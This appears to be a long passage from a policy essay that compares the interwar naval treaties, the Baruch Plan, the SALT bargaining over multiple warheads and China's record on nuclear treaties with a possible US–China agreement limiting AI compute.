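France wanted inspections as part of any general limit on land or air forces. Britain resisted them, mainly for fear of exposing its military weakness. Under the 1925 Treaty of Locarno, Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack, but its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and inspectors would have shown the French how little the guarantee was worth. American officials similarly worried that the Japanese would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

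The contrast supports Coe and Vaynman's view that arms control is rare because monitoring exposes secrets, but it doesn't explain why Japan later left a treaty that its rivals could easily monitor.

### The race moves to cruisers

The treaty limited the size of smaller warships to 10,000 tons and their guns to 8 inches, but not their number. Navies soon built heavy cruisers up to both limits, and Japanese planners came to regard these as "semi-capital ships". Japan also developed large submarines to wear down the American fleet on its way across the Pacific, and trained hard to make up for its smaller numbers. During a night exercise in August 1927, a double collision involving four of its cruisers caused 120 casualties.

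The United States tried to extend the 10:10:6 ratio to these smaller ships at a conference in Geneva in 1927. Britain wanted more cruisers to protect its empire, and its dispute with the United States broke up the conference. Japanese and British delegates had meanwhile drafted a compromise that would have given Japan 68.7 percent of the larger navies' strength in smaller warships overall. Navy leaders in Tokyo rejected it, though it was only 1.3 points short of their 70 percent target, which had by then become a matter of principle.

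At a second conference, in London in 1930, Japan accepted almost 70 percent of American tonnage overall, very close to the ratio it had sought, and equal tonnage in submarines. Its limit in heavy cruisers was 60 percent, but the United States promised to delay three of its own so that Japan would stay slightly above 70 percent until 1936. The treaty also extended the pause in battleship construction to the end of that year (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

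Kato Kanji, by now chief of the Naval General Staff, was furious. The submarine limit of 52,700 tons was about a third below what the navy wanted. He also asked why Japan should accept the old ratio for heavy cruisers when it already had over 80 percent of American strength in them. This was a better argument than the one he had lost in Washington, because the 1922 ratio had given Japan more than its existing share, while the same ratio in heavy cruisers gave it less, and the American promise only partly made up for that.

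### Ratio or politics

Opponents of the treaties gradually took control of the Japanese navy. In November 1930 an assassin fatally wounded Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed through the London agreement. Osumi Mineo, navy minister from 1933, forced out senior officers who supported naval limits. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to withdraw from the Washington treaty. It then demanded parity at another London conference, and walked out in January 1936 when Britain and the United States refused.

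Later that year Britain suggested renewing only the ban on Pacific fortifications. American officials opposed this because the ban had been a concession in exchange for a wider settlement, which Japan had abandoned.

Asada traces the breakdown to the fight over the ratio in Washington. Kato Kanji called the treaty unequal, and his followers spent the 1920s telling officers that Britain and America had coerced Japan. Yet Asada blames Japan's response to the treaties more than their terms. Ernest May, in the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, argues instead that the international order of the 1920s depended on the North American economy and collapsed in the Great Depression.

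The ratio was a grievance, but it probably does not explain Japan's withdrawal on its own. In 1928 a committee led by Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo still judged the Washington treaty "on the whole advantageous" to Japan, because it held the United States and Britain, both much stronger industrial powers, to a 10:10:6 ratio. A fixed ratio can protect the weaker power's share as well as the stronger power's. Japan had not overtaken the United States industrially by 1934, so that reasoning still applied, but the officers who believed it had lost control of the navy.

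Some of the damage came from the cuts, which a treaty with equal ratios could also have required. The naval academy admitted less than a fifth as many cadets in 1922 as in the previous year, and three of the young officers later involved in the May 1932 assassination plot came from the classes most affected. Kato Tomosaburo might have contained the anger, but he died in August 1923, and no later navy minister had his authority. Japan's aims also changed. After it seized Manchuria in 1931, a fleet that could keep the United States from interfering in China became more valuable.

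### How far the comparison with AI holds

The naval case shows that a follower can accept an openly lower limit when it expects to do worse in a race. Kato Tomosaburo had said that Japan would lose one. China might accept a fixed share of compute for the same reason, but only if it shared the American forecast. Its large investments in its own chip industry suggest that it expects to close much of the gap instead.

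Just as navies shifted to cruisers, developers would probably respond to a treaty cap on the compute used to train a model by training just below the cap and putting more effort into better methods. The follower would object most if negotiators then extended the ratio to its existing strengths. For China, those might include electricity generation or the use of AI across the economy.

Compensation would be harder to arrange in an AI agreement. If Japan had broken the treaty, the United States could have resumed fortifying its islands, but slowly enough to give Japan warning. Washington's possible concessions on chips lack this balance, since delivered chips are too hard to take back and rented compute is too easy to cut off.

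The comparison is weakest on verification. A large data centre, like a battleship, is hard to hide. Satellites can find it, and outsiders can roughly estimate its size. But its chips, like the aircraft factories of the 1920s, have both permitted and forbidden uses.

AI also changes much faster than navies did. The signatories of 1922 planned to meet after eight years to consider technical changes, a far longer period than the American lead in AI models, which is about eight months. Tonnage remained a usable measure of naval strength throughout the treaty, but the same amount of compute produces more capable AI each year.

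The naval powers mostly feared the cost of a race and what their rivals might do with the ships. They did not fear losing control of their own ships. A government that fears losing control of its own AI has a further reason to accept a limit, but it still needs a partner willing to make an offer. Hughes opened the Washington conference by offering to scrap American ships if the others did the same, although the United States was best placed to win the race. The Trump administration has made no comparable offer on AI.

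## US–Soviet bargaining under an American lead: the atomic bomb in 1946 and multiple warheads in 1970

In both 1946 and 1970, the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed the rule that suited its own position. In June 1946 the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb, which no other country had, provided that an international authority first took control of atomic energy. This offer went further than Hughes's in 1921. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls worked out afterwards. In 1970 the two governments had a similar dispute over missiles with several warheads, which the United States had tested and the Soviet Union had not.

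### The American plan

The plan began as a State Department report, written early in 1946 for a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote most of it. President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch changed the plan in several ways before presenting it.

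*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb. It would survey the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that turned them into dangerous material, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Countries could still do safer work, such as operating research reactors, under licence.

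The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) explains why inspectors alone would not be enough. Making fuel for a power station involves the same steps as making it for a bomb until very late in the process. Inspectors with full access could check that nothing went missing from mines and refineries, but nobody could yet measure the material accurately enough to do the same at plants that enriched uranium or extracted plutonium. If a plant handled 500 kilograms of plutonium a year and could account for it to within 2 percent, it could lose 10 kilograms without anyone noticing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six. The Commission therefore wanted an international agency to run these plants.

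This arrangement would also make cheating easier to recognise. Only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so if inspectors found anyone else running one, it would be a violation whatever its purpose. Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb, but that one that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret, and the other powers would have that long to respond.

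### The dispute over the veto

Because there would be little time to respond to a violation, Baruch wanted violators punished quickly. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could impose sanctions only if none of its five permanent members objected, so the Soviet Union or the United States could have blocked its own punishment. Baruch's plan removed the veto over such punishments.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, argued that this violated the Charter and treated the great powers as likely offenders from the start. In a February 1947 debate, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he agreed that violators should be punished, but only by the Council's normal procedure. He was more flexible about routine inspections, which he thought the control body could decide on by majority vote.

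American critics considered the argument over the veto pointless. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, observed that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act as they saw fit, and could even declare war. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of what the episode can teach about governing AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) agree that the veto probably had no strategic value. They add that Baruch had stressed it so heavily in public that he had little room to compromise.

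This argument is convincing about what would happen after a serious violation, since no UN vote would have restrained a great power that was ready to fight. But the veto mattered more to Moscow than the critics recognized. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, so without a Soviet veto they could have authorized an attack on the Soviet Union under international law. Baruch's plan would have removed the American veto too, but the United States had much less reason to expect to need it.

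### The Soviet reply

Gromyko presented the Soviet plan on 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech. According to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, the plan would have outlawed the production and use of atomic weapons and required states to destroy their existing stocks within three months and pass laws punishing violations within six. OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, notes that Gromyko wanted to consider how to ensure compliance only after the ban was in force.

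He cited states' agreement to ban poison gas in war as a precedent for banning a weapon that was even more dangerous to civilians. He expected a full system of control to take time even if all went well, and saw no reason to delay the ban until then. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that in July he told a committee the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, which could not guarantee peace without cooperation between nations.

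The ban on poison gas was a poor precedent for a ban on atomic bombs. Many states could make gas, so each had reason to fear retaliation in kind. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and after destroying them it would have had no way to tell whether another state was building its own. The UN Atomic Energy Commission concluded that a ban alone would not protect states that complied, and that it had to be part of a treaty with inspection and control.

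On 30 December the Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, expected Gromyko to oppose the report in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

### If the process had stopped halfway

Both plans would have ended in a world without national atomic weapons. They differed mainly in what each side would hold during the transition, which mattered because either side could withdraw before it was complete. Under the American plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working and the punishments were settled, but surveying uranium would be one of the Authority's earliest tasks.

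| Point at which the process collapses | What the United States has | What the Soviet Union has |
|---|---|---|
| American order, after the uranium survey | Its bombs and plants, and knowledge of Soviet uranium | A bomb programme with its sources of uranium exposed |
| American order, after the Authority takes over plants | Its bombs, and Authority plants on its soil that it could seize | No bombs, and less control over its own uranium |
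| Soviet order, after the bombs are destroyed | No bombs, but the plants and staff to make more | A secret bomb programme and the stronger army in Europe |

Zaidi and Dafoe call the order of stages in the American plan a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could leave after the first stages having given up little. Wallace made the same criticism to Truman at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and would have to show both before the Americans decided whether to continue the game. The uranium survey would have covered the whole world, including American deposits, but the United States had less to lose because it already had its bombs.

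A map of Soviet mines and laboratories would also have been a list of targets. Several American generals favoured a preventive attack during the atomic monopoly. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed turning Baruch's offer into an ultimatum, with atomic strikes on Soviet atomic facilities if Moscow refused. Such an attack was never American policy, but Soviet planners could hardly ignore the possibility.

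The order the Soviet Union proposed would have exposed the United States to a different danger. American forces had shrunk after the war and could not have stopped a Soviet invasion of Europe, so the United States relied on the bomb to deter one. The Soviet plan would still have left the United States ahead. It covered weapons but largely did not cover the plants that made their fuel, so the United States, having already built bombs, could have started again far sooner than the Soviet Union could have built its first.

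The Acheson–Lilienthal report had partly anticipated a collapse. It proposed spreading the Authority's plants across many countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the system broke down, and Baruch kept this idea. It might have worked once the Authority was fully running, when several powers could have seized a plant and each would have been about a year from a bomb. But it did not address the earlier years, when only the United States would have had bombs.

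Dividing the deal into smaller steps would still have left both sides exposed. For example, the United States could have destroyed a twelfth of its bombs each time the Soviet Union opened another twelfth of its territory to surveyors. But the United States would first have had to reveal how many bombs it had, which was a valuable secret because it had so few, still under 20 in 1947. The surveyors might also have found the most important uranium mines on their first trip. If the deal then collapsed, the Americans could rebuild their bombs and would still know where those mines were.

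The order of steps was therefore hard to agree on partly because some concessions are harder to reverse than others. A fair exchange has to match concessions that are about equally hard to take back, and in 1946 the two sides had few of these to offer. The State Department had briefly considered a looser sequence, in which work on one stage could begin before the previous one was finished, and presented it in Moscow in December 1945. This could have made American concessions come earlier, but it would not have made Soviet disclosures any easier to undo.

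### Whether either government wanted a deal

Much of the evidence suggests that the two governments would not have signed even a plan with a fairer order of steps, in which case the unfair order does not explain the failure. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center essay on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, quotes Gromyko's judgement forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either.

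The cables show some change in the Soviet position. In November 1946 Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control, and suggested adding a call for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin approved within two days. A few weeks earlier, a scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. The Wilson Center essay interprets the change mainly as an attempt to offer a coherent alternative while denying Washington any political gain from its monopoly. That seems right, since Stalin accepted inspection in principle but did not give way on the order of steps or the veto, and his bomb programme continued.

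American commitment was also weak. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the drafters of the Acheson–Lilienthal report believed in it, but Baruch's team would accept only a deal that required no substantial American compromise. By mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of a deal and was negotiating for propaganda.

Many American officials thought the United States could safely go without an agreement because they expected it to stay ahead for a long time. They believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to process it. The United States was also secretly trying to buy up the world's best uranium deposits, much as it later tried to keep advanced chips from China. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, still compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in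 August 1949. Two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

As in the earlier bargaining example, each government was confident about what would happen without a deal and had little reason to make a major concession. Secrecy made a deal even harder to reach. Everyone assumed that Stalin wanted a bomb, so refusing inspection could not hide that the Soviet Union was arming. But Coe and Vaynman show in their formal model that a state may stay closed even when its rival knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict. This fits the Soviet case well, since inspection could have revealed how far the programme had got and where an attacker would have to strike.

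Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, and that better policymaking alone would probably not have prevented it. They think agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power or a Soviet leadership willing to accept second place. They also warn against drawing too much from the outcome of a single case. The order of steps would have been a serious obstacle for leaders who wanted an agreement, though it may not have been what stopped Truman and Stalin.

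### Missiles with several warheads

After the first US–Soviet agreements on strategic arms in 1972, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* offered the failure of 1946 as a lesson for the next round of talks. The first round had already produced a similar failure. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) had opened in Helsinki in November 1969, and one of the main questions was what to do about multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs).

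A missile with MIRVs carries a small manoeuvring stage that releases its warheads one at a time, each on a course to a different target. To see why this worried people, suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If each missile has one warhead, an attacker who fires everything can destroy only 500 of the enemy's missiles and has none left. If each has ten warheads, 200 missiles are enough to attack all 1,000 silos, and the attacker keeps 800 in reserve.

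In a crisis, both sides would then be tempted to shoot first, because a government that may lose its missiles has a strong incentive to use them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes one school that favored arms control for the sake of stability and wanted to limit such weapons for that reason. Its members worried much less about missiles on submarines, which are hard to find and destroy.

The United States first flight-tested MIRVs in August 1968. It had nearly finished testing and was about to deploy the first ones when the second session of SALT opened in Vienna in April 1970. The Soviet Union had tested missiles that scattered several warheads over one area, but not a true MIRV.

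### A ban on testing or a ban on production

In Vienna the American delegation proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs but not on producing them, with on-site inspection. The Soviet delegation proposed a ban on producing and deploying them but not on testing, and rejected on-site inspection.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
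| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Checking | On-site inspection as well as satellites and radar | Each side's own satellites and radar |

Though similar, the two proposals would have had opposite effects on the American lead. No military would rely on a complicated new weapon it had never flown. A ban on tests that allowed production would therefore have kept the Soviet Union from acquiring MIRVs, while the United States could have stockpiled a design it knew would work. If the treaty had collapsed after three years, the United States could have started installing MIRVs at once, but the Soviet Union would still have had to begin testing.

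The American proposal would have preserved the existing US lead. The Soviet proposal would have prevented the United States from using what it had learned, while Soviet engineers could have spent three years catching up. If the treaty had then collapsed, both sides would have had a tested design but no stockpile.

The proposals also differed in how easily the other side could verify compliance. Flight tests take place in the open, where ships, radar and satellites can track several warheads as they separate and fall. Production happens indoors, and a missile in its silo looks much the same from above whether it carries one warhead or three. The Soviet Union proposed banning production, the activity hardest to observe from outside, and rejected inspections that might have detected violations.

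The American demand for inspection was also odd, because a ban on MIRV tests was the part of the deal that least needed inspectors. Inspectors could have confirmed that missiles already in their silos had only one warhead, but only the United States then had a tested MIRV to install, so this check would have protected the Soviet Union more than the United States. Moscow still refused inspections, as it had when they became an obstacle to a complete nuclear test ban in 1963.

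### Who wanted the ban to fail

Many critics have concluded that the Nixon administration added on-site inspection because it knew that Moscow would refuse. The timing supports them. A week before the Vienna session, the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons. The administration still deployed the first American missiles with MIRVs in June, during the talks, and its new proposal in August left out the MIRV ban. The Pentagon wanted the weapon, which could overwhelm a Soviet missile defence and would multiply American warheads without the cost of building more missiles.

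On a more charitable reading, officials who distrusted the Soviet Union could reasonably want more than satellites to protect them from cheating, and Congress would have asked how they intended to catch it. But the administration moved on without offering to drop the inspectors in exchange for a strict limit on missile tests, as a government that wanted the ban and worried only about checking it could have done. By the test Fearon suggests, such an offer would have been a sign that verification was the real obstacle.

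The Soviet government did little more to rescue the idea of a MIRV ban. It could have offered to ban testing, production and deployment all at once, which would have made American sincerity much easier to judge. But even this would have left the United States with a tested design, and the Soviet Union was developing MIRVs of its own. Neither government's proposal shows that it opposed any agreement, since the two went on to limit missile defences in 1972. On MIRVs, though, each seems to have preferred having the weapon to accepting the other's terms.

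### When the follower caught up

The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads. It allowed the Soviet Union more land-based missiles than the United States, about 1,600 against 1,054. American defenders of the agreement could reply that MIRVs gave the United States many more warheads.

That argument lasted only a few years. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and had them in service by the mid-1970s. Its missiles were larger than the American ones, so they could carry more warheads. The biggest, which NATO called the SS-18, could carry ten, while most American land-based missiles with MIRVs carried three. The Soviet Union had 308 launchers for the SS-18, so with that missile alone it could have aimed nearly three warheads at every American land-based missile.

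American strategists worried for much of the next decade that a Soviet first strike could destroy their land-based missiles. The government spent heavily on a new missile, the MX, and on schemes for hiding it or moving it around. In December 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser during the Vienna talks, said he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970, though he did not know what conclusion he would have reached.

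His doubt is fair, since a ban might have broken down anyway, and submarines kept the American deterrent safe even when the silos looked vulnerable. But the United States gained a lead of about five years and then faced a rival whose bigger missiles made better use of MIRVs. Later agreements capped the number of missiles with MIRVs but did not eliminate them. In 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, which would have removed MIRVs from land-based missiles, but it never came into force.

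### Before or after the leader has mastered it

By the time the MIRV talks began, it was too late for the simplest solution, which was to ban flight tests before either country had carried one out. If the two countries had agreed to this before August 1968, neither would have had a proven weapon in reserve, and each could have watched for the other's first test. The American lead in electronics would still have mattered if the ban had ended, but the Soviet Union would not have been accepting a permanent American monopoly on the weapon.

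President Johnson was about to announce the start of strategic arms talks in August 1968, the month of the first American MIRV test, but he called off the announcement when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. The talks began 15 months later, and the United States spent much of that time testing MIRVs. We can't know whether an earlier start would have produced a ban, because the Pentagon already wanted the weapon, but a ban would have been easier to negotiate.

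Banning a weapon before anyone has tested it is also difficult, because governments may not know whether it will work or who will be better at it, and few officials will give up something that might prove decisive. Uncertainty about who will win can make an equal rule easier to accept, but it can also leave the danger too vague for governments to bother negotiating. The atomic bomb was a special case because almost nobody outside the programme knew about it until the United States had used it, so public negotiation could hardly have begun earlier.

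AI development also has stages, such as training and deployment, that a treaty could restrict separately. Suppose an American company has just trained a much more capable model and its Chinese rivals are a year behind. A ban on training larger models would resemble the American proposal of 1970, because the United States could keep using its new model while China could not build an equal. A ban on deploying such models but not on training them would be closer to the Soviet proposal, because China could catch up while the American model sat unused.

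A limit agreed before either side had trained such a model would avoid part of this problem. But negotiators would have to define the limit in advance, and they would have little time, since the American lead in models is far shorter than the lead in MIRVs was. A ban agreed after training would be harder to trust, because a government could claim to have deleted the model's weights and keep a copy, which would be easier than keeping a stockpile of missiles.

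Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences that make AI harder to control than the bomb. Private companies do most of the work, many more people have the knowledge, and checking the supply chain would disrupt much more of the economy. Extra nuclear weapons also lose much of their value once a country is sure it can retaliate after an attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which a bigger lead in AI stops being useful. If governments believe that, the leading country will find it harder to decide that its lead is large enough, and its rival will be less willing to accept a rule that keeps it behind.

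## China and the nuclear treaties, 1963 to 2026

The Soviet Union was behind in nuclear weapons in 1946 and 1970, but it took part in the negotiations. China, which is now behind in AI, first encountered nuclear treaties as rules that stronger powers had written without it. It denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It still refuses to negotiate a limit on its warheads with the United States and Russia.

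### A test ban a year before China's first test

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. China was still 14 months away from its first nuclear test. On 31 July its government had called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" and accused the three powers of trying to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly". Taiwan Today's *Agreement to Disagree* (1963) reported the statement with open hostility.

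A month later, Premier Zhou Enlai explained the charge to Kenyan visitors in a conversation recorded in the Wilson Center's *Zhou Enlai’s Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation* (1963). Zhou said the nuclear powers could give up atmospheric tests because they already had the essential data. They kept the right to test underground, to build and store more bombs, and to share designs with their allies. A non-nuclear country that signed would in effect give up the right to have a bomb and would still face nuclear threats.

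Zhou was right about the data. The United States alone had carried out more than 200 atmospheric tests, so the treaty worked much like the later American proposal on multiple warheads, which would have banned tests that the United States had nearly finished. But Zhou exaggerated the effect on newcomers. The treaty did not forbid anyone to own a bomb, and China could have tested underground, though this was harder and China did not manage it until 1969.

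The Soviet Union had recently made the same complaint. According to the CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963), Chinese media gleefully reprinted a Soviet diplomat's August 1962 remark that a partial ban would give the West a one-sided military advantage. The Soviets replied that technology was changing fast, and what was unacceptable yesterday might be useful today. They had also promised in 1957 to help China build a bomb and, by China's account, broken the promise two years later. China therefore had reason to distrust its stronger ally as well as its enemy.

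Washington denied that the treaty was meant to keep China from getting the bomb, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* reported. The denial was incomplete at best, because in July President Kennedy had told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on ways to limit or prevent Chinese nuclear development. Khrushchev was not interested and told Harriman that it would be "a long, long time" before China had a nuclear force of any importance.

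China's own proposal was to destroy all nuclear weapons. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* called for states to begin by closing their foreign bases, setting up nuclear-free zones, stopping exports of nuclear weapons and ending all tests, including underground ones. Like the Soviet plan of 1946, this would have required the existing nuclear powers to give up their weapons, while the country proposing it had only a programme to give up.

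Sinha (1964), in *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone*, saw the proposal as a tactical cover for the Chinese bomb. Sinha worked for the foreign ministry of India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962, but the evidence mostly supports this reading. In October 1963 Foreign Minister Chen Yi told Japanese journalists that nuclear weapons were "a mark of a first-class power". In November 1964, five weeks after China's first test, an official editorial ruled out joining a test ban treaty even if it also covered underground tests, according to *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* (1965). China had asked for an end to all tests the year before, although only as part of total disarmament.

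China's complaint about the nuclear monopoly was fair, but addressing it would probably not have stopped the Chinese programme. On the day of its first nuclear test, China said in its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) that one aim of the bomb was to break the monopoly, and promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

### Two classes of state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, made the division between states with and without the bomb a legal one. Any state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state. It may keep its weapons but must not help others get them, and must negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, with no deadline. All other members give up nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear material. In return, they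 are entitled to peaceful nuclear technology.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows nuclear weapons only to states that tested one before 1 January 1967, and it does not cap those states' arsenals. China qualified with its first test in October 1964, 26 months before the cutoff. If the programme had run three years late, China could have joined only by disarming, the same condition India has faced since its first nuclear test in 1974.

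China nevertheless stayed out and called the treaty discriminatory, according to the Arms Control Association. Sha Zukang, who led China's arms control diplomacy in the 1990s, also said in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016) that China felt no responsibility for the treaty because others had negotiated it before Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations. Staying out also left China freer to sell nuclear technology. In 1983 it secretly agreed to supply Algeria with a research reactor, according to a Carnegie Endowment timeline (2001).

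Sha described China as "history sensitive" and recalled powers that had invaded, colonised and bullied it. That history includes what Chinese people call the unequal treaties. Starting in 1842, Britain and then other Western powers, Russia and Japan forced China to open ports, surrender control of its tariffs, exempt foreigners from Chinese courts and give up territory, including Hong Kong. A treaty that openly gives some states fewer rights than others is easy to attack in a country that remembers this. But the memory can't have been decisive, because the NPT still divided states into the same two classes when China joined.

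### What had changed by 1992

In August 1991 Premier Li Peng told the visiting Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, that China had decided in principle to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty* reports that Kaifu was the first leader of a major industrial democracy to visit since the army killed pro-democracy demonstrators in 1989. It also reports that France had announced earlier that year that it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers outside the treaty, and that a senior American official had gone to Beijing in June, largely to ask for China's signature.

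That same year, the Algerian reactor was discovered and the United States imposed sanctions over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan. The Congressional Research Service (2002) counts China's accession to the treaty in March 1992 among several steps meant to calm concern about its exports. *The Evolution of China's Nonproliferation Policy since the 1990s* also credits American pressure, China's worry about its image, and a growing recognition in Beijing that proliferation was dangerous.

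China could keep all its warheads when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had to accept limits on its exports. Members may sell nuclear material and equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under international inspection.

Three years later the members had to decide whether to extend the treaty permanently or for a fixed period. Many developing countries wanted a limited extension, which would have kept some pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm. Sha recalled that Beijing decided at the last minute to support a 25-year extension, partly because a permanent treaty would let the five nuclear powers keep their weapons permanently. He said he got the decision reversed after his delegation had reached New York.

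By his account, he made three arguments. First, many of the countries sponsoring a permanent extension were developing states friendly to China. Second, the sponsors already made up a majority of the 178 members, so the extension would pass anyway. Third, other governments would take a 25-year term to mean that they had 25 years to prepare a bomb, which was in nobody's interest, "certainly not a nuclear-weapon state's". He was recalling, two decades later, a debate he says he won. Still, his third argument is the opposite of Zhou's in 1963. China now had a stake in keeping other states from getting the bomb, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011) called the treaty a cornerstone.

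### The last of the five to stop testing

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, placed greater demands on China's own weapons programme. On 5 October 1993 China promised to help conclude the treaty by 1996, according to CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford University report sympathetic to the Chinese delegation. China tested a nuclear bomb that same day and six more during the talks. On 29 July 1996 it announced a moratorium on testing in a statement about its latest test, which the IAEA circulated to other governments in *Communication of 1 August 1996 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1996). China signed the treaty in September, directly after the United States, a fact the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions with some pride.

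By the time China signed the test ban, it had an effective nuclear force, which CISAC lists among its reasons for signing. But China had stopped after 45 tests, while the United States had carried out more than 1,000, so the ban still preserved a huge American lead in test data. Zhou had objected to this in 1963. China could now accept it because it wanted a force able to retaliate, and that did not require matching American knowledge. CISAC adds that Beijing put economic growth first and wanted a peaceful world in which to pursue it.

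China negotiated hardest over two clauses. One covered inspections on its territory, which it feared other states would abuse. Under the final text, inspectors can visit the site of a suspected test only if 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council agree. China also insisted that the treaty take full legal effect only once every state able to test had joined, including India, which refused. The treaty is still not in force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. China's signature was a real concession, but it binds China less than its role in the talks suggests.

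### The refusal to limit warheads

During Trump's first term, the United States asked China to join it and Russia in a three-way limit on nuclear weapons. In *Practical Ways to Promote U.S.-China Arms Control Cooperation* (2020), Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment who was then based in Beijing, explains why China refused, starting with the difference in the size of the arsenals. The United States had about 3,800 warheads and China probably had fewer than 300. Beijing could have accepted equal limits, but Washington would not have. Zhao thought the two countries were no more likely to agree on proportional cuts, or on a Chinese freeze in return for American cuts.

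Some invented figures show why a proportional cut would hurt the smaller force more. Suppose an American first strike could destroy 90 percent of China's warheads, and missile defences could stop 20 of those launched in reply. With 300 warheads, China would have 30 left after the strike, and 10 would get through. If both countries first cut their arsenals by 30 percent, China would have 210 warheads and the United States 2,660. After the same strike, China would have 21 left, and one would get through.

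China mainly fears American strengths that a warhead treaty would not limit, such as missile defence and satellites that might track its mobile missiles. Zhao therefore suggested a single equal ceiling on the combined number of launchers for land-based medium-range missiles and long-range forces. China led in the first category and the United States in the second, but their totals were similar, so each could have kept its own mix. The proposal is a clever way to handle unequal rivals, but China has since built some 300 new missile silos, so the totals may no longer match.

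China's arsenal has also grown. Public estimates put it at about 600 warheads in early 2025, against some 3,700 for the United States, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. The American advantage has shrunk from about 13-to-1 to 6-to-1 without any treaty. When Trump again proposed talks with both Russia and China in August 2025, the Chinese foreign ministry called the idea neither reasonable nor realistic. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Its expiry in February 2026 left China with no existing limit to join and no assurance that the American force would stay the same size.

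A government in China's position has a reason to wait, much as Dulles did in 1955. A freeze in 2020 would have held it to fewer than 300 warheads, and one in 2030 might allow it more than 1,000. Outsiders can't distinguish this motive from a sincere view that the larger powers should cut first. They may be able to if China keeps refusing after the gap between the arsenals has narrowed much further.

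Zhao also reports that many Chinese experts are sceptical of arms control with the United States, which he traces partly to inexperience. They doubt that inspections could catch cheating by the more technologically advanced side, and they fear that inspections would be a cover for spying. American debates usually start from the worry that the less advanced side will cheat, but the more advanced side looks more dangerous from Beijing because it knows more ways to hide a violation and more about how to use what its inspectors see. Zhao proposed letting Chinese officials watch practice inspections, and advised Washington to begin with limits that satellites could check. China's leaders also cannot be seen to enter talks under American pressure, which may be one reason Li gave the news about the NPT to a Japanese visitor.

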